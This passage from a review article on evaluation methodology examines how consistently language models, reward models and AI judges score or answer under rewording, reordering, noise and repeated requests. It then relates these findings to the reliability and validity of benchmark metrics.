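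Embeddings solve only half of this problem. BERTScore can match "medicine" with "drug" because their embeddings are similar, so the paraphrase would score well above 0. But the contradiction would still score highly, because BERTScore averages over tokens and eight of the nine words in the longer sentence have an exact counterpart. If those eight match with a cosine of 0.95 and the closest match for "not" has a cosine of 0.60, the final score is 0.93. An entailment model is better suited to this case because its training data includes labelled contradictions.

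### How people rate pairs of answers

In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared similarity metrics with ratings from 2,976 people. They took 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts that users had sent to chatbots, and generated ten answers to each with one of three small open models. Participants rated pairs of answers to the same prompt from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged the ratings after dropping the highest and lowest.

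The instructions included an example for each point on the scale. The pair "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" illustrated a 2, and the pair "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" illustrated a 5.

Over the whole study, the metrics correlated fairly closely with people's ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations for all pairs and for two of the three models. "Sentence embeddings" means the cosine similarity between one embedding of each answer, computed with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

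| Metric | All pairs | Llama, stories | Llama, user prompts | Mistral, stories | Mistral, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

No metric was best in every case, and the differences between metrics were smaller than those between models or types of prompt. Most correlations were lower on real user prompts, where the answers were also longer.

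Easy cases probably raise all of these figures. The ten answers to each prompt make 4,500 pairs in total, but only 2,938 were distinct pairs of different answers. The rest were repeats or pairs of identical answers, which every metric scores at its maximum and people nearly always rate 5.

The researchers also tested semantic entropy, which uses an entailment model to sort a set of answers into groups with the same meaning:

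semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

where p(g) is the probability that an answer falls in group g. It is 0 when all answers mean the same and 0.61 when they split 70/30 between two meanings. Semantic entropy matched people's ratings less well than sentence embeddings did. One possible reason is that it treats two answers as either equivalent or different, while the participants could give partial credit.

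That could also help explain why entailment did so well for Raj and colleagues, whose volunteers had only two labels. The two studies differ even more on word overlap, which had a correlation of 0.32 in the earlier one. Wu and colleagues repeated identical prompts, which tend to produce similar phrasing, so shared words may have been a better sign of shared meaning. Answers to reworded prompts won't necessarily have such similar phrasing.

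### Scoring advice in a simulated crisis

Entailment models handle long answers poorly, as Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) found in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They asked five language models to advise the US president in an invented crisis with China over Taiwan, and collected 20 answers to the same prompt in each run. When they grouped the answers by entailment, almost every answer was in a group of its own, because each contained a detail the others lacked. All five language models looked almost completely inconsistent, so the method couldn't distinguish them.

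The researchers therefore defined inconsistency as 1 minus a rescaled BERTScore, averaged over all 190 pairs of answers. To test this measure, they had GPT-4o mini answer the TruthfulQA questions and then edit its own answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, reordering clauses or sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took an inconsistency of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning.

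This is good evidence that the measure treats a synonym as a smaller change than an unrelated word, which word overlap cannot do. But the edits that changed the meaning were extensive. One turned an answer about George Washington Carver popularising peanut butter into one about Milton Hershey and chocolate. The test did not isolate small edits that reverse the meaning, such as adding "not". Shrivastava and colleagues cite earlier work that found BERTScore less sensitive to small errors in texts with similar wording, so a contradiction made by such an edit could easily score below 0.25.

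In the crisis simulation, all five models' answers varied far more than synonyms or reordering would explain. Missed contradictions can't account for this, because they would make the models look more consistent. But two answers that recommend different, compatible steps would also get a high inconsistency score, which might explain the result. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, and the second advised spending $200 million on automated defences and authorising non-lethal force. The two answers differ in substance, but a president could follow parts of both.

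At a temperature of zero, rewording the prompt produced about as much inconsistency as repeating an identical prompt at 0.2, and much less than repeating it at 1.0. Rewording affected GPT-4 even less.

### Reward models and small edits

Reward models score an answer to a prompt without a reference answer. Developers use them to train language models and to choose the best of several outputs. RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the better answer higher, so random scoring gives 50% on average.

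Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. They tested ten leading models: seven classifiers that score each answer and three language models that name the better one. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after six of the changes for three classifiers and one language model, Skywork-Critic. Some changes apply only to certain items, so a model's starting accuracy varies between changes.

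| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | URM 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around each text | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 87 → 86 | 95 → 95 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 85 → 84 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 85 → 73 | 92 → 82 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 98 → 91 | 97 → 83 |
| Comment "bad" on both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 86 → 89 | 99 → 99 |
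| "Bad" on the correct program, "good" on the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 86 → 15 | 99 → 42 |

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the better solution always gives its final answer in a box and the worse one always gives it under a heading, so a model can pick the right solution by its layout. When the researchers swapped the formats, Skywork-Reward lost more than 20 points and InternLM2 lost none.

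Misleading comments reduced performance the most. Three of the four models in the table fell below 50%, although the comments don't change what the programs do. Adding such comments is a deliberately hostile edit, unlike the typos and paraphrases, which resemble what a reward model would meet in ordinary use.

The paraphrase results are harder to interpret because a language model rewrote the prompt and both answers, and the researchers made only small manual checks that the meaning was unchanged. If the rewriting made the worse answer clearer or removed one of its flaws, the two answers would have become harder to tell apart.

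After 18 of the 28 changes, the classifier with the highest original accuracy was also no longer first. A new leader is weak evidence by itself, because the best classifiers were often only a point or two apart. The format swap had a broader effect, reversing the order of five of the 21 pairs of classifiers and moving InternLM2 from third to first.

### Training reward models to ignore wording

As a remedy, the researchers trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For a prompt x, an answer y with a human score s, and a paraphrase y′, the training minimises

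(R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²,

where R is the model's score. The first term rewards agreement with the human score, and the second penalises any difference between the answer and its paraphrase. The researchers set the weight α to 10.

On Chat Hard, the RewardBench items that require subtle distinctions, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the changed items rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. The training helped less with paraphrases, where the drop shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, than with other changes the model had never seen in training. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate than the standard one even on the changed items.

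When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, an AI judge preferred the new reward model's choice in up to 59% of cases. The judge, Llama-3-70B, had also written the training paraphrases, so human ratings would be a stronger test.

### Judging each pair in both orders

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of the order in which it reads them. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this mattered in Lit2Test, a leaderboard for research proposals. Four models each read 200 sets of four related papers and proposed a small experiment for each set, stating in advance which result would prove their hypothesis wrong. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared all 1,200 pairs of proposals for the same papers in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts.

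The judge picked the same winner both times for 950 pairs. For the other 250, the judge reversed its choice or declared a tie at least once. The table shows the results for each pair of models.

| Models compared | First model wins in both orders | Second model wins in both orders | Depends on order or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 38 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 | 154 | 7 | 39 |
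| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 180 | 4 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 | 143 | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 166 | 11 | 23 |
| GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93 | 46 | 61 |

Verdicts were unstable most often when the two models were of similar strength. They were unstable in 36% of the comparisons between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but in only 8% of those between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

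The researchers left out the 250 unstable pairs and ranked the models in the order GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2. They then drew 10,000 random resamples of all 1,200 pairs, ranked the models on the stable pairs in each, and got the same order every time. Leaving out the unstable pairs makes the gaps look wider. GPT-5.2 won 70% of its stable comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but would have 63% if the unstable ones counted as half a win each. Counting them this way doesn't change the order, which changes only if every unstable pair goes to the lower-ranked model. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtakes GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 overtakes GLM-5, but the top two models remain ahead of the bottom two.

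Resampling can't detect a bias that affects the judge in both orders, such as a preference for one model's style. Wang and colleagues checked for this with tests much like the invariance and directional tests in CheckList. The judge rated the two versions a tie in all 120 comparisons when part of a proposal was reworded without making it worse, and chose the original in all 120 when one part was given an obvious flaw. Subtler flaws also lowered the judge's preference for a proposal, though less reliably.

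A second AI judge from another developer produced the same ranking. Three computer science students also judged a sample, and the majority agreed with Gemini on 34 of the 39 stable pairs where the students had a clear winner. The students agreed with one another only modestly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so their judgments can support the broad ranking but not individual verdicts.

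Gemini ran at a temperature of 1, and the main results include no repeats of identical comparisons. Some of the 250 unstable pairs may therefore reflect run-to-run variation rather than the effect of order.

### Sending a judge the same request again

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured run-to-run variation directly. They had planned to study how well a model can predict from a partly finished solution whether the final answer will be right. Before starting, they preregistered (publicly fixed) the level of repeatability the model had to reach. The model failed both of their main tests.

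In the first test, a model running at a temperature of zero estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. When the researchers repeated the requests, the probabilities moved by a median of only 0.007. But the median Spearman correlation between the original and repeated rankings of the four solutions was 0.40, far below the required 0.90. A correlation of 0.40 would result, for example, if the first solution dropped to third and the second and third each moved up a place.

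The rankings were unstable because there was usually little to rank. Only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions, and the smallest gap between two solutions' probabilities was typically about 0.0000000003, so a tiny shift could reverse their order.

In the second test, a judge ranked ten candidates at a time. The researchers resent 100 byte-identical requests the next day and required 99% of the full rankings to match, but only 78 did. The top choice was still the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of pairs of candidates kept their order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed by one swap between adjacent candidates. The same judge would therefore look unreliable or nearly perfect depending on whether the test required identical full rankings or counted pairs.

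In a follow-up with ten rounds over two days, waiting overnight made almost no difference. The median share of identical rankings was 80.5% between rounds on the same day and 80.0% between rounds on different days. Across four commercial providers, the medians ranged from 74% to 88%.

Batching probably contributes to the variation. Providers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly alter the rounding in a model's calculations. On a server the researchers controlled, running software designed to prevent this, 98.7% of valid rankings matched when the server was otherwise idle, compared with 89.3% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Zhu and Zhang do not claim that batching explains the variation at the commercial providers, because they could not observe how busy those servers were.

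They recommend fixing the number of calls to a judge in advance, then combining its rankings, for example with a Borda count. In a simulation based on the observed variation, two combined rankings were identical 94% of the time with three calls each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. Combining calls would not have helped the arithmetic test. In a separate simulation, even 500 samples per solution never reached the required correlation, and in more than a third of the groups at least two solutions had exactly the same score, so there was no order between them to recover.

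## The newest models: high averages and changed answers

Developers have since replaced many of the models in the earlier tests, so current systems may not share their instability. Three studies from 2026 tested newer models, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, adding irrelevant text before an exam question usually left average accuracy almost unchanged, but success on some individual questions rose or fell sharply. In the second, the best models answered nearly all of a set of easy questions correctly on a single attempt, but did noticeably worse when they had to be right on every attempt. In the third, three of four leading models made almost the same choice between a gamble and a sure payment however the researchers presented the options.

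### Nonsense before the question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested whether irrelevant text changes how well a model answers a question. They joined strings of three to eight random letters into ten blocks of 10,000 tokens each, then put a block before each question as a separate message. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of expert-level questions) and SimpleQA Verified, which asks for short facts. The researchers drew 500 questions at random from each set except GPQA, where they used 190.

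Eight models answered every question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, at a temperature of 1. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of right answers with the nonsense minus the share without it. Over N questions,

average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.

Gains and losses cancel in the first formula but add up in the second. Suppose the nonsense lowers a model's success rate from 90% to 50% on one of ten questions, raises it from 50% to 90% on another, and doesn't affect the other eight. The average change is zero, but the instability is 8 points.

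Instability measures how much a model's chance of answering correctly changes, so unlike a flip rate, it doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another. It also has to be corrected for random variation. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of 20 attempts at the same prompt would differ by about 13 percentage points on average. The researchers estimated this noise by resampling the runs without nonsense, and subtracted it.

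Each cell in the table gives the average change in accuracy, then the corrected instability, in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HLE | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 / 2.4 | +0.6 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 1.4 | −0.9 / 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 / 4.6 | −0.8 / 6.2 | −1.5 / 3.1 | +0.4 / 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 5.6 | −0.2 / 1.0 | −0.7 / 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 / 4.8 | −0.2 / 3.0 | −0.2 / 1.2 | −5.9 / 6.9 |
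| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 5.4 | +0.6 / 6.6 | −1.1 / 2.5 | −0.4 / 4.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 / 8.3 | −3.0 / 11.3 | 0.0 / 2.7 | −1.8 / 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 3.6 | −2.1 / 1.2 | −0.2 / 0.8 | −0.5 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 / 5.9 | +8.5 / 13.6 | +0.7 / 3.1 | −2.0 / 7.0 |

Average accuracy moved by less than one point in 21 of the 32 cases. The two numbers in a cell also show roughly how much the gains and losses cancelled out, because gains minus losses equal the average change and gains plus losses equal the instability. GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro gained about 2.15 points on some questions and lost the same amount on others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA is an exception, gaining about 11 points and losing only 2.6.

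Zhang and colleagues attribute 88.3% of the total change to the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most. On the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions that worsened most, they report average losses of 10.0 points for GPT-5.5, 26.2 for GPT-5.4 and 47.3 for Mistral Large 3.

The correction for luck probably makes the models look steadier than they are. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the corrected instability (1.2) is smaller than the average change (2.1). The true instability cannot be smaller, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the average. The researchers also used half of the runs to choose the worst-hit tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. This loss was larger than the corrected figure in 31 of the 32 cases.

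### What the nonsense does to a ranking

Adding each model's average change to its original accuracy gives the ranking that a leaderboard would show with the nonsense in place. On HLE and SimpleQA, the order of the eight models stays the same. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 falls from second to fourth, which reverses two of the 28 pairs of models (a Kendall's tau of 0.86). The GPQA ranking changes most, with five reversed pairs and a tau of 0.64. Four of the five reversals occur because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rises from sixth to second.

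A stable ranking reveals little about performance on individual questions. Mistral Large 3 kept its rank on SimpleQA, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 51.6 points.

The unstable questions differ from model to model, so a benchmark's designers can't remove one set of questions to fix the problem for every model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Chance alone doesn't explain this, because each model's changes were repeatable. When the researchers split a model's runs in half, the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Badly written questions don't explain the changes either. Three AI models flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked information, and the flags did not predict which of GPT-5.4's answers would change.

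The changes are unrelated between models, so they tend to average out over hundreds of questions, which helps explain why most of the rankings held. They average out less for someone who relies on a model for one type of question.

Random letters are an artificial test, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens, web pages and conversations in which GPT-5.4 had answered 20 other questions from the same dataset. All of them caused instability, and the earlier conversations caused the most. These conversations are also the closest to ordinary use, since people often ask several questions in one conversation. The length of the added text mattered too, although as few as ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect.

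Training that raises a benchmark score can make a model less steady. On the original MMLU, the version of Gemma 4 12B trained to follow instructions scored 78.5%, compared with 58.5% for the version without that training. But the trained version lost an average of 40.7 points on the worst-hit tenth, compared with 24.5 for the other. For these smaller models, the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer letter and didn't correct for noise, so the figures can't be compared with those in the table.

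### An exam that requires sixteen right answers

The questions in that experiment were hard. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, instead tested whether models always succeed at tasks most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Their benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November, has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three related ones. The researchers tested 18 models and used three main measures:

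- **pass@1** is accuracy on a single attempt.
- **family pass@4** measures the ceiling of a model's ability, giving credit for success at least once in four attempts.
- **family pass⁴** measures the floor, giving credit only for success on every attempt across the whole family.

Under the last rule, a model must answer all four prompts in a family correctly on each of four attempts, so it fails the family if even one of its 16 answers is wrong (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

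The models gave six answers to each prompt, more than the four the rule needs. A common way to handle the extra answers is to average the score over every possible set of four. A prompt with one wrong answer in six then scores 1/3, because 5 of the 15 sets leave out the wrong answer.

The five best models scored 96 to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. Because nearly every model scores close to 100% on family pass@4, the gap adds little information to family pass⁴.

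### How much repetition explains

Some drop is unavoidable when a test requires repeated success. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time will be right four times in a row with probability 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. The top five models average 85.8%, so repetition alone could explain most of their drop if their answers were independent.

Family pass⁴ requires 16 right answers, so a model with 97% single-attempt accuracy and independent errors would score only 61.4%. The top five models scored far higher. GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the exam, had a single-attempt accuracy of 97.8%. Independent errors would give it a family score of 70.1%, but it scored 92.4%.

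The difference means that errors cluster. For example, a model might never make a mistake on 90% of families and be right 70% of the time on each prompt in the difficult 10%. Its single-attempt accuracy would be 97%. It would have a 0.3% chance of getting all 16 answers right in a difficult family, so its family pass⁴ would be about 90%. But it would get each difficult prompt right at least once in four attempts 99% of the time, so its ceiling would look almost perfect.

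This invented model closely resembles the leaders on all three measures, even though it is equally likely to succeed on every prompt in a family. A large Family Reliability Gap therefore doesn't show that small variations in a question confuse a model. Kelly and colleagues also score repeated attempts at a single prompt, as pass⁴, which helps separate the effect of those variations from inconsistency on the same prompt. A model's pass⁴ must lie between its family pass⁴ and its pass@1. Astra's pass@1 is 97.8% and its family pass⁴ is 92.4%. Some of that 5.4-point difference comes from repeating the same prompt, and the rest from having to succeed on four prompts instead of one.

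The prompts in a family also differ more from each other than the rewordings in most consistency tests do. According to Faisal, the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. A picture with different objects can have a different correct answer, so a model that gave the same answer to all four prompts could fail. One variant may also be harder than another. Family pass⁴ is best read as a strict test of a skill rather than an invariance test.

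### The order of models on the exam

The top three models kept the same order under the stricter score. On a single attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 97.3% and Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes the results as a reshuffling of which AI counts as most dependable, but lists the same three models in the same order for reliability.

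The top five models were within about two points of one another on pass@1 but spread across almost 12 on family pass⁴. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, scored 80.5% on family pass⁴, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The wider gaps make it easier to tell good models apart, but 136 families is a small sample. The standard error could be as high as 2.3 points for Astra and 3.4 for Carbon, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

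The choice of questions may also have favoured some developers. A seed prompt qualified only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Google and Anthropic each supplied two of these models and OpenAI supplied one. The exam may therefore contain more questions that exposed weaknesses in Google's and Anthropic's models. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this would help OpenAI, whose models took the first two places.

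The scores also don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers discarded easy prompts that all five older models answered correctly every time. Rojas writes that the best model still gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong, but that figure applies to families, each of which requires 16 right answers. On single attempts, Astra was wrong about once in 45.

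People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. This implies that more than a third of the seeds had one rater answer wrongly. The top models scored higher on single attempts, but on the full set of prompts rather than the seeds alone. A fair comparison of reliability would need people to answer whole families of prompts several times.

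### Sixty-eight ways to offer a gamble

The third study, *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 2026), gave models choices with no right answer. Each model chose between a sure payment and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a game currency) and a 50% chance of nothing. The sure payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and each model faced every amount 50 times. The researchers then estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure payment at which a model is indifferent between the two options.

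The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. A model that switches to the sure payment at 8 tokens is risk averse, because it gives up some expected winnings for safety. A risk-neutral model takes the gamble when the sure payment is 9 tokens and has no preference at 10. If it takes the sure payment at 10, its certainty equivalent in this test is about 9.5.

The researchers tested four current models with the full set of prompt changes. They reversed the options, asked for the answer in three formats, and presented the 11 payments together or separately. They also wrote 37 versions that restated the same information, for example as "5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance", and 31 that added a sentence, such as one stating that a financial adviser would review the answer.

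The study's stability figures measure spread, so a larger number means a less stable model. Run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. The other columns give the largest difference between versions, in tokens. For the two kinds of rewording, the researchers left out the fifth of versions that varied most.

| Model | Run-to-run variation | Option order | Answer format | Payments together or separate | Restated | Added sentence |
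|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 0.431 | 1.459 | 0.860 | 0.907 |

Mikaelson and colleagues report a run-to-run variation of 0.312 for Claude Opus 5 and no more than 0.04 for any of the other three models. They write that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable" than the others, but "more" is almost certainly a slip for "less", since they go on to contrast the near-zero spreads of the other models with the larger ones for Opus 5.

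Some of the spread for Opus 5 may come from chance rather than from the changes to the prompt. If each version's estimate varies by 0.312 through chance alone, and the errors are roughly normal, the middle four-fifths of the estimates would span about 0.8 tokens. The observed spreads for rewording, 0.860 and 0.907, are barely larger. The highest and lowest of the three estimates for answer format differed by 0.431, and chance alone would give a difference of about 0.5. Presenting the payments together or separately had a much clearer effect. Those two estimates differed by 1.459, whereas chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.35.

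The zeros for the other models also need careful interpretation. The figure leaves out a fifth of the versions, so about seven of the 37 restatements could have had a different result without affecting it. The payments also rise in steps of one token, so a model whose switching point moved from 9.2 to 9.8 would make the same choices.

The researchers also tested 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Newer models were generally steadier than older ones, and larger models steadier than smaller ones, with some exceptions among the small versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The full-size models also moved closer to risk neutrality, with the certainty equivalent rising from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. This test varied the option order, the answer format, the grouping of the payments and whether the prompt asked for an explanation first. It did not include the 68 rewordings,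 so the evidence for a trend is limited to OpenAI's models and these four kinds of change. The evidence for steadiness under rewording comes only from the four current models.

### Why the gamble is steadier than the exam

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they more often choose by calculating expected value. A 50% chance of winning 20 has an expected value of 10, whichever option comes first and however the prompt describes the odds. A model that makes this calculation compares the same number with the sure payment each time, so the presentation has little effect on its choice. Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse than the other leading models across the wider study, and adjusted its choices more to the subject at stake. Without a single numerical rule, its choices would have more room to vary.

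The experiment with nonsense text supports the idea that answers change most where a model is already unsure. If a model sometimes got a question right and sometimes wrong without the nonsense, its answers to that question tended to change more when the nonsense was added. The correlation was 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues used separate runs to measure uncertainty and change. Measurement noise would have limited the correlation to about 0.43 even if the relationship were perfect. Uncertainty did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse.

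This also explains why the hardest questions looked stable. On HLE, where no model scored above 13%, instability was lower than on MMLU-Pro for all eight models. A model that almost always fails has little room to get worse. On the gamble, a model that calculates the expected value is close to the opposite limit, where it almost always succeeds and has little room to improve. Humanity's First Exam is easy on average, but it includes only seeds on which at least one older model had been unreliable.

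Reasoning before answering reduces the uncertainty on some tasks. When the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss on its worst-hit tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. Many of the errors that nonsense introduced on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, which a model can catch by writing out its working. On SimpleQA, where almost all the errors were false facts, the loss on the worst-hit tenth fell less, from 11.8 to 7.6 points.

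Reasoning helps less when a model misreads a picture. If it miscounts the mugs in an image, for example, more careful arithmetic won't correct the total. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the exam's 544 prompts include an image. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved results much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols.

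The gamble and the nonsense experiment had two models in common, the full-size GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, both run with built-in reasoning turned off. GPT-5.4 was steadier on the gamble, but not on the harder exam questions preceded by nonsense. There it was less stable on three of the four datasets, with instability of 4.6 against 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 6.2 against 5.6 on GPQA and 3.1 against 1.0 on HLE. The first two differences are within the margin of error, and GPT-4.1 had few correct HLE answers to lose.

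## What a gap between rank and consistency says about a metric

A system can rank high on a leaderboard and still change its answers when a tester rewords the questions. This gap between rank and consistency may mean that the leaderboard's metric is invalid, so that its scores don't support the conclusions people draw from them. But the gap can also come from a brittle system, from software that misreads correct answers, or from chance. Researchers can tell these causes apart with further checks, some of which need no new answers from the system.

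### From a failed test to an invalid metric

Five things must be true before a failed consistency test counts against the metric. Earlier cases show how each can turn out false:

- The edits kept the correct answer the same. Changing "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" did not.
- The answers changed more than they would have on identical prompts. About a quarter of JEV's instability under reordered options was run-to-run variation.
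- The edits affected some systems more than others. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy for most of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, but it hardly changed their order.
- The metric caused the problem. Phi-3-mini's habit of picking option A came from the model, not from the scoring.
- The conclusion people draw from the ranking requires stable answers. A company that will always use one fixed prompt may only need to know which model does best with it.

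*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, explains that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. In one of the review's examples, GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives in moral dilemmas, but many of their preferences reversed when other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This is strong evidence against the claim that the models hold stable moral preferences, though it does not refute the narrower claim that they made those choices under the original labels.

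### How unreliability limits validity

Psychologists distinguish a test's reliability from its validity. Lin applies three kinds of reliability to language models. Internal consistency is how coherent the results are across different questions about the same trait. Test–retest reliability is how stable scores are when the same test is repeated. Parallel-forms reliability is how stable scores are across prompts with the same meaning, which is what a rewording test measures.

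In the classical theory of testing, an observed score is the sum of a true score and an error. Here the true score is the average a model would get over all suitable wordings, and the error is the effect of the wording the tester happened to use. Then

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

highest possible correlation with anything else = √reliability.

Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and prompt wording adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 6. The observed variance is 64 + 36 = 100, so the reliability is 0.64. Even if the true scores correlated perfectly with the models' usefulness at work, the observed scores would correlate with it at only 0.8. A tester can estimate reliability by scoring the same models on two equivalent sets of wordings and correlating the results.

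Reliability also depends on which models are in the table. The same wording error would give a reliability of 0.9 if the true scores had a standard deviation of 18 points, but only 0.1 if it were 2 points. A benchmark can therefore reliably separate weak models from strong ones and still be almost useless for ranking the top models.

The limit assumes that the errors are unrelated to whatever the scores are compared with. Two benchmarks that share a format may also share errors, which can make their rankings agree even when they measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and examined which pairs of benchmarks ranked the models alike. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (regression weights of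 0.275 and 0.138). Agreement between two leaderboards is therefore weaker evidence of validity when both use the same kind of scoring.

A reliable metric isn't necessarily valid. A leaderboard that ranked models by average answer length could produce the same order every week without measuring their ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks for validity. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

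BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, does badly on the second check. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A consistency test might miss this problem, because a model could give the same answer to every wording of the item.

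### Four explanations for the gap

The table gives a check for each explanation and the result that would support it.

| Explanation | Check | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The metric rewards a shortcut | Enter a program that uses only the shortcut | The program ranks near the top |
| The system is brittle | Have people grade its answers to each wording | Its correctness changes more between wordings than between repeats |
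| The scoring rule misreads good answers | Grade the saved answers again by another method | Much of the instability disappears |
| The difference is noise | Repeat identical prompts and resample the questions | The order changes about as much as it did after the edits |

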